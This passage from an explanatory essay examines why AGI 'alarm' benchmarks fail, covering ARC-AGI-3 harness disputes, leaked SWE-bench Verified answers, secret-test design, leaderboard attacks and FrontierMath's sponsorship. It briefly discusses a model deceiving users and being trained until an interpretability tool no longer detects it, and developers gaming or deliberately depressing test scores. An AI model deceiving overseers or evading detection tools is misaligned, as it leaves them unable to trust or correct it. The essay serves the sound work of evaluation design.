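This is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material. The public puzzles had been online for years, so this evidence doesn't show that Google had targeted the test. It also doesn't show how much of the score came from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that secret items need to be unseen and also different in kind from the public ones.

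### ARC-AGI-3, a test announced as a warning

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two of them completed.

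The secret games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. This seems to have had the intended effect, since an entrant in the 2026 contest told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict the official score.

A system's score on each level compares the number of actions it took with the number a fairly good human player took:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

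A system that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system can earn a small bonus for beating the human, and later levels count for more. A total of 100% therefore means the system completed every game about as efficiently as a fairly good human player seeing it for the first time. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

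Semafor reported that, according to ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 would warn people when true AGI arrived. Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Few tests have come closer to being publicly announced as an alarm. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave 0.37% as the best result at launch, and the April revision of the paper gave 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

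ARC Prize wanted to know how well a model could do without special help, so it also tried to rule out targeting. It won't report official scores on the public games, and it showed how little such scores mean by publishing a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves. It doesn't accept a harness built for these games either.

Tests before the launch showed why. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness using three of the games. On a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize took this as proof that hand-made harnesses don't carry over to new games, but this one seems to have carried over to some and not others.

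The scores then rose quickly. All those in the table are from the semi-private set.

| Date | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's standard | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | One using OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |

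OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. Enabling these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

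Some readers compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the public games are easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set, using the same harness for both.

Chollet replied that a harness was not allowed if it was built for the benchmark or given knowledge of its format. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that he accepted general settings available to any customer, provided that the tester disclosed them and the cost. This distinction is sensible because a system that can't remember its own plans may fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

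When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize therefore tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs of about $26,000 for the 62.7% run and $19,000 for the 99.9% run. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The model still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features and the reasoning setting at "none". In a run at maximum effort with those features, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

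ARC Prize called this a major milestone and said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The higher score still spread widely. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. On 28 October, the news site EconoTimes was still reporting the same two results.

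Other companies say they have cleared the games with an older model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, says the same model scored 99.95% with the harness it offers to all its customers. If these claims are correct, the low scores in July were partly due to the standard harness, and the models themselves may have improved less suddenly than the table suggests.

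Nobody outside the companies knows how much they trained their models for the games. ARC Prize can reject a harness, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data, and it promises in its paper to discount targeted gains only "to the extent possible". The result is also hard to use as an alarm. Anyone who had taken a human-level score as the signal would have had to decide in September which harness counted, and the test's makers would then have told them that even the higher score was not enough.

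### SWE-bench Verified and its leaked answers

Leaked answers undermined the programming test SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it whenever they released a leading model. It contains 500 problems from 12 public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write a fix that passes checks it can't see.

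In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Often the checks required a detail that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so a correct fix could fail.

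That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. It should therefore have been very hard for a model with no inside knowledge to score much above 84%. In a test like this, the last few points of a score may depend more on what the model has seen than on how well it writes code.

OpenAI first noticed the leak in GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One problem, involving the software Django, depended on an option called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django's developers had added this option in about version 4.1.

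To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about every problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from its identification code alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the conversations, and people then reviewed the strongest examples.

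These conversations show that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it gives no figure. Nobody had to cheat for the models to see the answers. Developers train models on public code because it is useful, and this code contained the fixes. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

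OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and less serious leaks. In a later post, OpenAI reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Either real progress or preparation for the test could produce such a rise.

### Fires that people are trying to start

Engineers generally design fire alarms for accidental fires. Nobody earns anything when the alarm sounds, and a fire doesn't burn differently because there is a detector. With AGI, large companies are working hard to build what the alarm is meant to detect, and passing the test brings them publicity.

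Some aeroplane passengers want to smoke in the toilet and would gladly disable the smoke detector, so the law forbids tampering and sets heavy fines. A similar rule for an alarm test could forbid developers from training on its items or close imitations of them, although somebody would have to check the training data to enforce it. A designer could also use several unrelated tests, just as some smoke detectors combine a sensor that is good at detecting fast flames with one that is good at detecting slow, smouldering fires.

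While a pass brings only praise, a developer who wants publicity would like its system to pass, and targeting the test could cause false passes. If a pass meant a halt to its work or new regulation, the developer might instead try to keep the score down, perhaps by choosing a poor harness or giving the testers too little time. The test could then miss a system that should have passed.

### When training for the test produces the ability

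ARC-AGI's makers wanted researchers to try to beat it because they thought AI research was neglecting the ability to learn new things from a few examples. The prize drew 1,430 teams in 2024, and winners had to publish their methods to collect the money. The benchmark succeeded in directing research, and Chollet and colleagues credit the contest with advances such as test-time training, in which a system goes on learning while it takes the test.

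Training for a test can also produce the ability that the test is meant to measure. A child who practises enough different sums will probably learn arithmetic. Similarly, a model that practises on thousands of different games may learn to explore and work out the rules, because this works better than memorising a strategy for each game. This depends on how varied the practice is. Tens of thousands of practice problems helped language models to beat the Winograd schemas, but the designers of that test didn't think the models had learned common sense.

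Targeting could make both capable systems and false passes more likely. Suppose it raises the false-pass rate from 20% to 70%, as before, but also raises the share of systems that are generally capable from 10% to 30%. Out of 1,000 systems, 270 capable ones and 490 incapable ones would pass, so a system that passed would have about a 36% chance of being generally capable, slightly higher than the 33% without targeting. The pass itself would still be weak evidence, because it would raise the probability only from 30% to about 36%.

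A published test can also remain useful for showing that a system is not AGI. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements that any general intelligence should meet and publishes a test for each. The tests present streams of meaningless signals, and the system has to learn to predict what comes next. A system that fails any of them isn't generally intelligent, provided Šprogar has chosen the right requirements. But he says a pass means something only if the developers didn't know the tests, and he knows of no system that has passed under that condition. Ruling out AGI is a reasonable use for an open test, but an alarm has to rely on passes.

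### How to tell ability from preparation

A tester can compare the gain on a well-known test with the gain on a private test that measures the same ability in a different form. Suppose that from one model to the next, the score rises from 20% to 80% on the known test but from 20% to 35% on the private one, a quarter of the gain. If the two tests are about equally hard, preparation for the known test probably explains much of the difference.

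Guanghan Ning did something like this with Witness, his private benchmark of puzzle games, after Claude Opus 5 set its record on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic had developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes. The model scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other leading models, and its gain over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

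Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the unusual game might be an isolated failure. Claude Opus 4.8 had also beaten its successor on a few ARC-AGI-3 games while doing much worse overall. Ning later said that Claude Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones. He expects developers to train for ARC-AGI-3 first and for a wider range of tasks later, as they did in programming, moving from simple tests to frequently updated contests and then to systems that do useful work. A handful of games could not settle the matter. A tester would need results from many unfamiliar games, preferably written after the developer had finished the model.

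Other tests of general ability can help too. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 61 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. But its ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard harness was eight times the older model's. This contrast suggests a fairly narrow improvement, though the index covers many abilities that the ARC-AGI-3 games don't test, and it may have been too easy to show the difference. Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version the next day.

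Testers can also look for signs that a model was prepared for a test, as OpenAI did when it had one model question others about the SWE-bench problems. A model that can recite an answer has almost certainly seen it, but failure to recite one is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't prepared, because practice on similar tasks may leave it with no answers to recite.

The developer could get the most direct evidence by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one practised on tasks resembling the test, and then giving both copies the test and some new, different tasks. If the copy with the extra practice did better on both, it had gained a broader ability, but if it did better only on the test, the practice had mostly taught it the test. Training a large model twice would be very expensive, so a developer might try this on a smaller model, though the results might not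 hold for the larger one. The developer could also let an outside auditor search the training data and practice tasks for anything similar to the test.

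## Keeping the particulars confidential

Developers can't prepare for an alarm test if they never find out what it contains, so its false-pass rate should stay close to the rate the designer measured on ordinary systems, and a pass will remain good evidence of general intelligence.

One proposal for secret testing, from the AI safety community, is mainly about interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a model is computing. Such a tool might one day detect that a model is deceiving its users. But if a developer trains the model until the tool no longer detects deception, the model may only have become harder to interpret. Under the proposal, trusted evaluators would buy up new tools, keep them from developers and use them only to test leading models. They would tell a developer that its model had failed, but not how. The developer couldn't just patch that fault, so it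 would have to look for problems itself before the test.

The argument applies fairly well to tests of general ability, as long as developers want their systems to pass. Secrecy doesn't stop a developer that wants its system to fail from submitting a weakened model.

Another objection is that evaluators lack the power to fail anyone. They depend on the laboratories for access to models, and an evaluator that announces a failure and refuses to explain it may not get access again. Secret verdicts would probably need legal backing and regulators who watched the industry closely. For an alarm test, this objection matters mainly once a pass has burdensome consequences.

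### What a tester can hide

A tester can hide six things, which the table lists roughly from the least secrecy to the most.

| What the tester hides | What this prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Copying from the answer key | Little, since anyone can still check the questions |
| Questions | Memorising the answers or working them out beforehand | Outsiders can't find faulty questions |
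| Marking rules | Shaping answers to suit the marker | Developers can't tell whether the marking was fair |
| Subject area | Practice on similar tasks | Most experts can't judge what a pass would mean |
| Scores | Choosing between models by their results | Nobody outside can see how close systems are to passing |
| The test's existence | Any deliberate preparation | The public can't respond to a pass |

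Machine learning contests often hide only the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how hosts such as Kaggle publish the test data and score the list of answers that each entrant sends in. A rich AI company could defeat this secrecy by paying specialists to answer the questions.

Keeping the marking rules secret matters more when a program does the marking. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a large academic exam for AI models in which OpenAI's o3-mini decides whether each answer matches the official one. A developer who knows which program marks the answers could look for wording that it tends to accept. This is much harder with short, exact answers than with a long piece of work. The rules also include the pass mark. A tester who keeps that secret could change it after seeing the result, so someone else should have a copy beforehand.

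Hiding the subject area is probably the most useful step for an alarm test, because it makes it difficult to train a system narrowly for the test. It also cuts the designer off from criticism. Hofstadter and Boutilier could point out the weakness of the Winograd schemas only because they knew what the test was. The designer could consult a few critics who promised to keep the test secret, though each one would add to the risk of a leak.

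A subject is also harder to replace than a set of questions. If it leaks that the alarm test involves, say, running a simulated shop, the tester has to think of a new subject. Cryptographers usually avoid this problem by publishing the design of a cipher and relying on a secret key, which users can change if it leaks. A tester could similarly announce a range of subjects and keep only the tasks secret. The range would have to be so wide that a developer couldn't prepare for all of it without making the system much more general.

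A government or a laboratory could even keep the whole test secret and use the results as private evidence, though a secret test can't serve as a public alarm. Its testers could use an ordinary customer account to give a model the tasks, which would be hard to pick out among millions of other requests. But they could test only released models this way, with whatever safety filters the developer had added.

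### The hidden questions of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The organisers, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also kept a private set of questions to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones. They later collected enough new questions for a second private set. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the exam and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without pictures. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. They added that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI, because the exam consists of closed questions with known answers.

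Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions is reliable only if the private set is large enough. Suppose a model scores 60% on the public questions and 50% on equally difficult private ones. With 500 private questions, chance would rarely produce even half that gap, so the model probably did better on the public questions because they were published. With only 50, a ten-point gap could easily be luck.

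The questions were never entirely secret, however. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the organisers accepted it only if the models did badly. They logged over 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions on to human reviewers. The companies' servers therefore received the questions before the exam existed, presumably including many that ended up in the private sets. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that any company misused the questions, but someone who needed to keep an alarm test secret for years couldn't collect tasks this way. They could instead try the tasks on downloadable models run on their own computers.

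Selecting questions that current models get wrong guarantees low scores at first, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, but it may also pick out those models' particular weaknesses instead of tasks that need general ability. The next generation of models may lose those weaknesses without being much more general.

Publishing the questions did let outsiders find mistakes. The organisers offered rewards for error reports and had students work through a sample in full. After two rounds of checking, they estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions. In September 2026, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reported a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers chose questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

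Similar mistakes in a secret test would limit the score that even a perfect system could reach, as in SWE-bench Verified. If that limit was below the pass mark, the alarm would never go off, and nobody outside the testing organisation could find out why.

A secret test therefore needs slower checking than Humanity's Last Exam had at first, when reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. It also needs several checkers for each question. In a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18% when several reviewers and the question's author could discuss each question. It rose to 25% when a single expert's dissent counted as disagreement, which suggests that a lone checker would throw out some good questions.

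### Giving the test to a third party

An outside body is the obvious choice to hold the questions for a developer's alarm test, since the developer could easily look at them if it held them itself. The British government has one that already works partly in secret. The AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote that it keeps the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It publishes only some of its results and withholds information that is commercially sensitive or bears on national security.

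The same document does disclose that the abilities tested include chemical, biological and cyber ones, and it describes the main types of test. It also reports that AI models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A developer could learn from this the subject, the number of questions and how well earlier models had done, but not the questions themselves. It could still train its next model on a great deal of microbiology.

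The institute looks for particular dangers and doesn't try to measure general intelligence, although it hopes that its work will give early warning. It is not a regulator, doesn't declare any system safe, and leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. If it ran an alarm test on the same terms, it could tell ministers that a system had passed, but it couldn't make a company act.

Secrecy also makes the evaluators harder to check. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a laboratory might drop hints about the tasks, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Supporters of secret testing expect it to be easier to monitor a few evaluators than to design a test that still works after publication. That seems plausible, but they haven't worked out who would monitor the evaluators.

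### Fresh questions and tasks invented on the day

If the testers use each question only once, it matters little who sees it afterwards. They can publish the old questions so that outsiders can look for mistakes. They can also give a new model both old and new questions to see whether publication has affected the scores.

The main drawback of using fresh questions is the cost. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam were $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. At the higher rate, a new set of 100 questions would cost $500,000. A government could afford that once or twice a year, but it is too expensive for a laboratory that wants to check a model at every stage of training. New sets also vary in difficulty, so the testers would have to try each one on the same people, or on a few older models, to be sure that the pass mark still meant the same thing.

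Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, proposed in January 2026, goes further, because the task doesn't have to be set in advance. According to *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, a judge plans several days of work for either an AI system or a skilled professional. Either one gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. The work might begin with training as a call centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person would.

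Ng wants the task kept secret because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see. A judge who is free to choose the task can also probe whatever seems doubtful. The test's goal is realistic too, since most people would expect an AGI to learn a desk job in a few days.

One job is a small sample, though. Suppose a limited system could do 40% of the jobs a judge might choose, and a generally capable one could do 95%. The capable system would then be only about 2.4 times as likely to pass a test on one job. With five unrelated jobs, the capable system would pass all of them 77% of the time and the limited one about 1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 76. That is strong evidence, but getting it would take several judges weeks of work.

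Judges may also be more predictable than they think. In *The Batch*, a thread on the forum of Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, one user doubted whether any task a person designs can be new enough to avoid familiar patterns. If most judges choose call centres, bookkeeping and travel booking, developers will train their systems for those jobs. The testers could reduce this problem by drawing jobs at random from a long list of occupations. They would also have to make sure that nobody helped the system over the internet and that the developer didn't adjust it during the several days of the test.

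### How secrets get out

Most of the leading models run only on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer to store or study the questions, but the testers can't easily tell whether it has complied. ARC Prize accepts this risk for its semi-private puzzles. To avoid it, the testers would have to run the model on their own machines, which developers are reluctant to allow because a copy of the model is worth a lot of money. Cryptographic methods might let each side keep its secret from the other, but without them the testers should assume that the developer has seen every question they have used.

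People leak information too, sometimes just by changing jobs. An evaluator who joins a laboratory can't forget what the test was about, even if she never repeats a question. Suppose each person who knows the subject has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance of at least one leak within five years is then 87% in a group of 20 and 40% in a group of five. The 2% is a guess, but the comparison shows why the group should be small. The testers can also divide the knowledge. If each of 50 specialists writes two tasks and never sees the other 98, one careless specialist can expose only two.

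Even when nobody leaks anything, a developer who chooses models by their scores will partly be choosing lucky ones, and the size of the effect depends on the length of the test. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a developer tries 100 models, each of which would get 50% of such questions right in the long run. Chance will spread their scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

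The best of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top model will score about 62%. Longer tests reduce the effect, as the table shows.

| Number of questions | Best of 10 models | Best of 100 models | Best of 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 51% | 52% |

A developer can do better by combining the models. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which a contestant submits many lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of those lists on each question. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 random lists, a contestant who knew none of the answers would score about 70% on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, but 50% on new questions.

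The attacker needs the scores and the answers in each list. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can record its answers, and the testers supply the scores.

### How much each result reveals

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a test result reveals, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it can reveal at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits. A pass or fail can reveal at most one bit. The answers to 100 yes-or-no questions contain 100 bits, so working them all out would take at least 16 scores or 100 pass-or-fail results.

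These are upper limits. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, most of its scores will fall between 40 and 60, and a score reveals about 4.4 bits on average. A pass or fail reveals less than one bit on average when the result is easy to predict, and only about 0.3 bits if 5% of systems pass. Developers therefore learn very little from an alarm test that systems almost always fail, provided that the testers withhold the score.

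### Blum and Hardt's Ladder

Contest organisers want to publish scores, so they need another way to limit what entrants learn. Blum and Hardt suggest announcing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score. With a margin of 5 points, an entrant whose best score is 50% would see no change after scoring 53%, but would see the new score after scoring 57%.

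This method, called the Ladder, works because the displayed score can't change often. With a margin of 5 points, it can rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, even if the entrant submits thousands of models. The entrant therefore learns from most submissions only that the model was not much better than the last one that raised the score.

If k is the number of submissions and n the number of test questions, the voting attack can make ordinary scores wrong by an amount that grows in proportion to

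√(k ÷ n).

For the Ladder, Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows no faster than

(log k ÷ n)^(1/3).

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten, but increases the second by only about a quarter.

They also used 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams to test a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition and that entrants don't always exploit the scores they see.

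The Ladder is weaker if one entrant can pose as several. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, to keep the same accuracy, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many questions. An AI company might get the same advantage by testing models through its partners or by sharing results with another company.

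### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose another remedy for cases where the developer has practice questions similar to the secret ones. The tester compares the system's average scores on the two sets. If they are close, the tester only confirms the practice score, which the developer already knows. If they are far apart, the tester gives the score on the secret set plus a small random amount. After a fixed number of these answers, the tester stops answering altogether. The tester also varies the cut-off for "close" at random, so that the developer can't use it to work out the exact score.

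In their experiment, they created 10,000 practice examples and 10,000 secret ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Because the labels were random, no method could predict them more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst chose 500 features that seemed to predict the labels in both sets, combined them, tested the result on the secret set again and measured an accuracy of over 63%. When the analyst could use the secret set only through the new method, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

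*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad ideas this method can catch grows only with the square of the number of secret examples. The constants in the proof are a bigger problem for a small test. Suppose a tester wants to answer 100 queries to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and at most ten corrections. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, the guarantee requires about 14 million secret questions. They say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer examples. Still, nobody should expect the guarantee to hold for an alarm test with 100 tasks.

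### Pass or fail, then stop

Their simplest idea suits an alarm test better. If a developer has received k bits of information about a test, it can have seen at most 2^k different sequences of results. Each sequence might lead it to submit a different system next. The chance of a false pass caused by luck with the questions is therefore at most

2^k × β,

where β is the chance for a system that the developer chose without any information. Dwork and colleagues apply this to a method that answers only yes or no, and limits both the number of queries and the number of times the answer is yes.

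An alarm test can be stricter still if the testers report only "pass" or "fail" and retire the questions after the first pass. Until then, the developer sees only fails. Because only one sequence of results is possible, the developer could have listed in advance which system it would submit after each fail. The total chance of a false pass after m attempts is therefore at most m × β.

With 100 yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of 70%, a system that guesses has about a 0.004% chance of passing. After 100 such attempts, the chance of at least one pass is no more than 0.4%. If the testers had given out full scores instead, and the developer had recorded the answers, the voting attack would have produced a pass more than half the time.

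This calculation covers only luck with the particular questions. It doesn't account for leaked questions, or for developers guessing the test's subject and practising it, either of which raises β. Limiting the number of attempts would help a little, since developers learn from each fail at least that they need to keep trying.

Withholding scores also means that nobody outside can watch systems approach the threshold, which is a serious loss for an alarm meant to give people time to prepare. The testers can still record the full scores, show them to a few officials, and test more often as systems get closer. They would have to be careful about testing more often, because a company whose models were suddenly tested every month might guess the reason.

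## Making a secret test believable

Keeping an alarm test secret so that developers can't prepare for it also prevents outsiders from checking it. A company whose system passes can claim that the questions were faulty or the marking unfair, and the testers can't answer in detail without revealing the questions. This gives people who thought AGI was far off an easy reason to keep thinking so.

Even mild distrust of a test makes a pass much weaker evidence. In the earlier example with a 2% false-pass rate, a pass raised the probability that a system was capable from 10% to 83%. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the test is broken, and that capable and incapable systems would each pass a broken test half the time, a pass raises their probability only to 44%. If the testers could reduce that doubt to 5%, a pass would raise the probability to 69%.

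### A loud and simple alarm

In 2023, someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI had no fire alarm proposed that volunteers build one. The alarm would have to detect that AGI was near, although the proposer admitted that nobody would learn how well it did this until too late. It would also have to be loud, meaning very public and easy for journalists to use, and its result would have to be as simple as a number or a yes or no, with details available for the few people who wanted them.

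The proposal was based on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show, in minutes to midnight, how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. The clock was then 76 years old and still made the news. The AI version would give the year, or perhaps the month, in which to expect an event that can be described in one sentence. The proposal left the choice of event open, and it is closer to a forecast than a test.

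A confidential test could meet the first requirement better than a public one, because developers would find it harder to prepare for. It could also be simple, since a result of "passed" is easier to understand than a predicted date.

Making a secret test loud is harder. The testers can publicise the test's existence and its result, but if no system passes for five years, journalists will have nothing to report and people may forget about it. Briefly announcing after each round that no system has passed would help, and would tell developers very little. The bigger difficulty is that a small group will want details. Most people will never read them, but journalists will ask experts what a pass means, and experts who haven't seen the details may say that they can't tell.

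The Doomsday Clock works without this kind of inspection. It expresses a panel's judgement, so readers can only decide whether to trust the panel. That has been enough to get news coverage, but an alarm meant to make companies or governments do something expensive has to do more than get coverage.

### What a reader can find in a test

Ernest Davis, who helped to design the Winograd schemas, thinks researchers should not accept this kind of secrecy. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2018) considers using school science exams to test AI. Some exams, including the SAT, the American college admission test, were available to researchers only if they promised not to disclose the questions. Davis wrote that they should "under no circumstances" agree to this, because the harm of being unable to discuss how a program handled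 particular questions would outweigh the benefit of using an official test.

His own paper is good evidence for this view. He couldn't use a real SAT physics test, so he worked through 75 questions from a commercial practice paper. One question describes two charged objects that stay the same distance apart in space with no outside forces acting on them. The expected answer is that both charges are positive, but both could also be negative. Only eight questions needed any knowledge of the everyday world, and most of those needed very little.

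Davis also looked at a question from a New York State test for nine- and ten-year-olds. It gave the noon temperature on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and asked children to predict the next one. The expected answer was 54. A program that only continues number sequences would get this right, while one that knew something about weather might refuse to answer. A question like this can therefore contribute to both false passes and missed passes.

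Specific examples also help people correct exaggerated claims. When researchers reported that a system called ConceptNet had matched a four-year-old on a verbal IQ test, headlines said AI was as smart as a four-year-old. Davis pointed out that a child of that age can make up stories, chat and sometimes follow directions, none of which ConceptNet could do.

His objection is strongest for benchmarks, because researchers use them to learn what is wrong with their systems. But experts will need the same kind of detail to decide what a pass in an alarm test means, so the secrecy should end once the test has served its purpose.

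### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with secret questions and, at first, a secret sponsor. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, the mathematicians signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email problems or put them in shared online editors. The news site Ars Technica reported that the questions remained unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

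On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, a new version of Epoch AI's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

The following month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the arrangement. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot version. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. Outside reviewers could therefore check the questions and answers only if OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, agreed.

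Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the LessWrong post and called the lack of openness a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its sponsor until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one, and had told others nothing.

He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Some readers wanted this in writing. One contributor answered that a written promise would hardly be more reassuring, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others worried that OpenAI would test many small experimental models on the problems and keep whatever changes raised the score, a use the promise didn't clearly cover. OpenAI denied having used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

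The held-out set could have settled some of this, but it wasn't ready. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician said his team was still developing it. He added that they had not yet verified the 25% score, though he personally believed it was genuine. Even the finished set would keep only the solutions secret, and OpenAI could afford to pay mathematicians to work those out.

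None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But it damaged people's trust in Epoch AI, and the damage would have been worse if the test had been meant as an alarm. One commenter suspected that some contributors took part hoping to help build "bright line warning signs" of dangerous AI, and instead gave a leading developer a better way to measure its progress. The designer of an alarm test can avoid this dispute fairly easily by telling everyone, before they contribute, who is paying, who owns the questions and who can see them.

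### Errors in 42% of the problems

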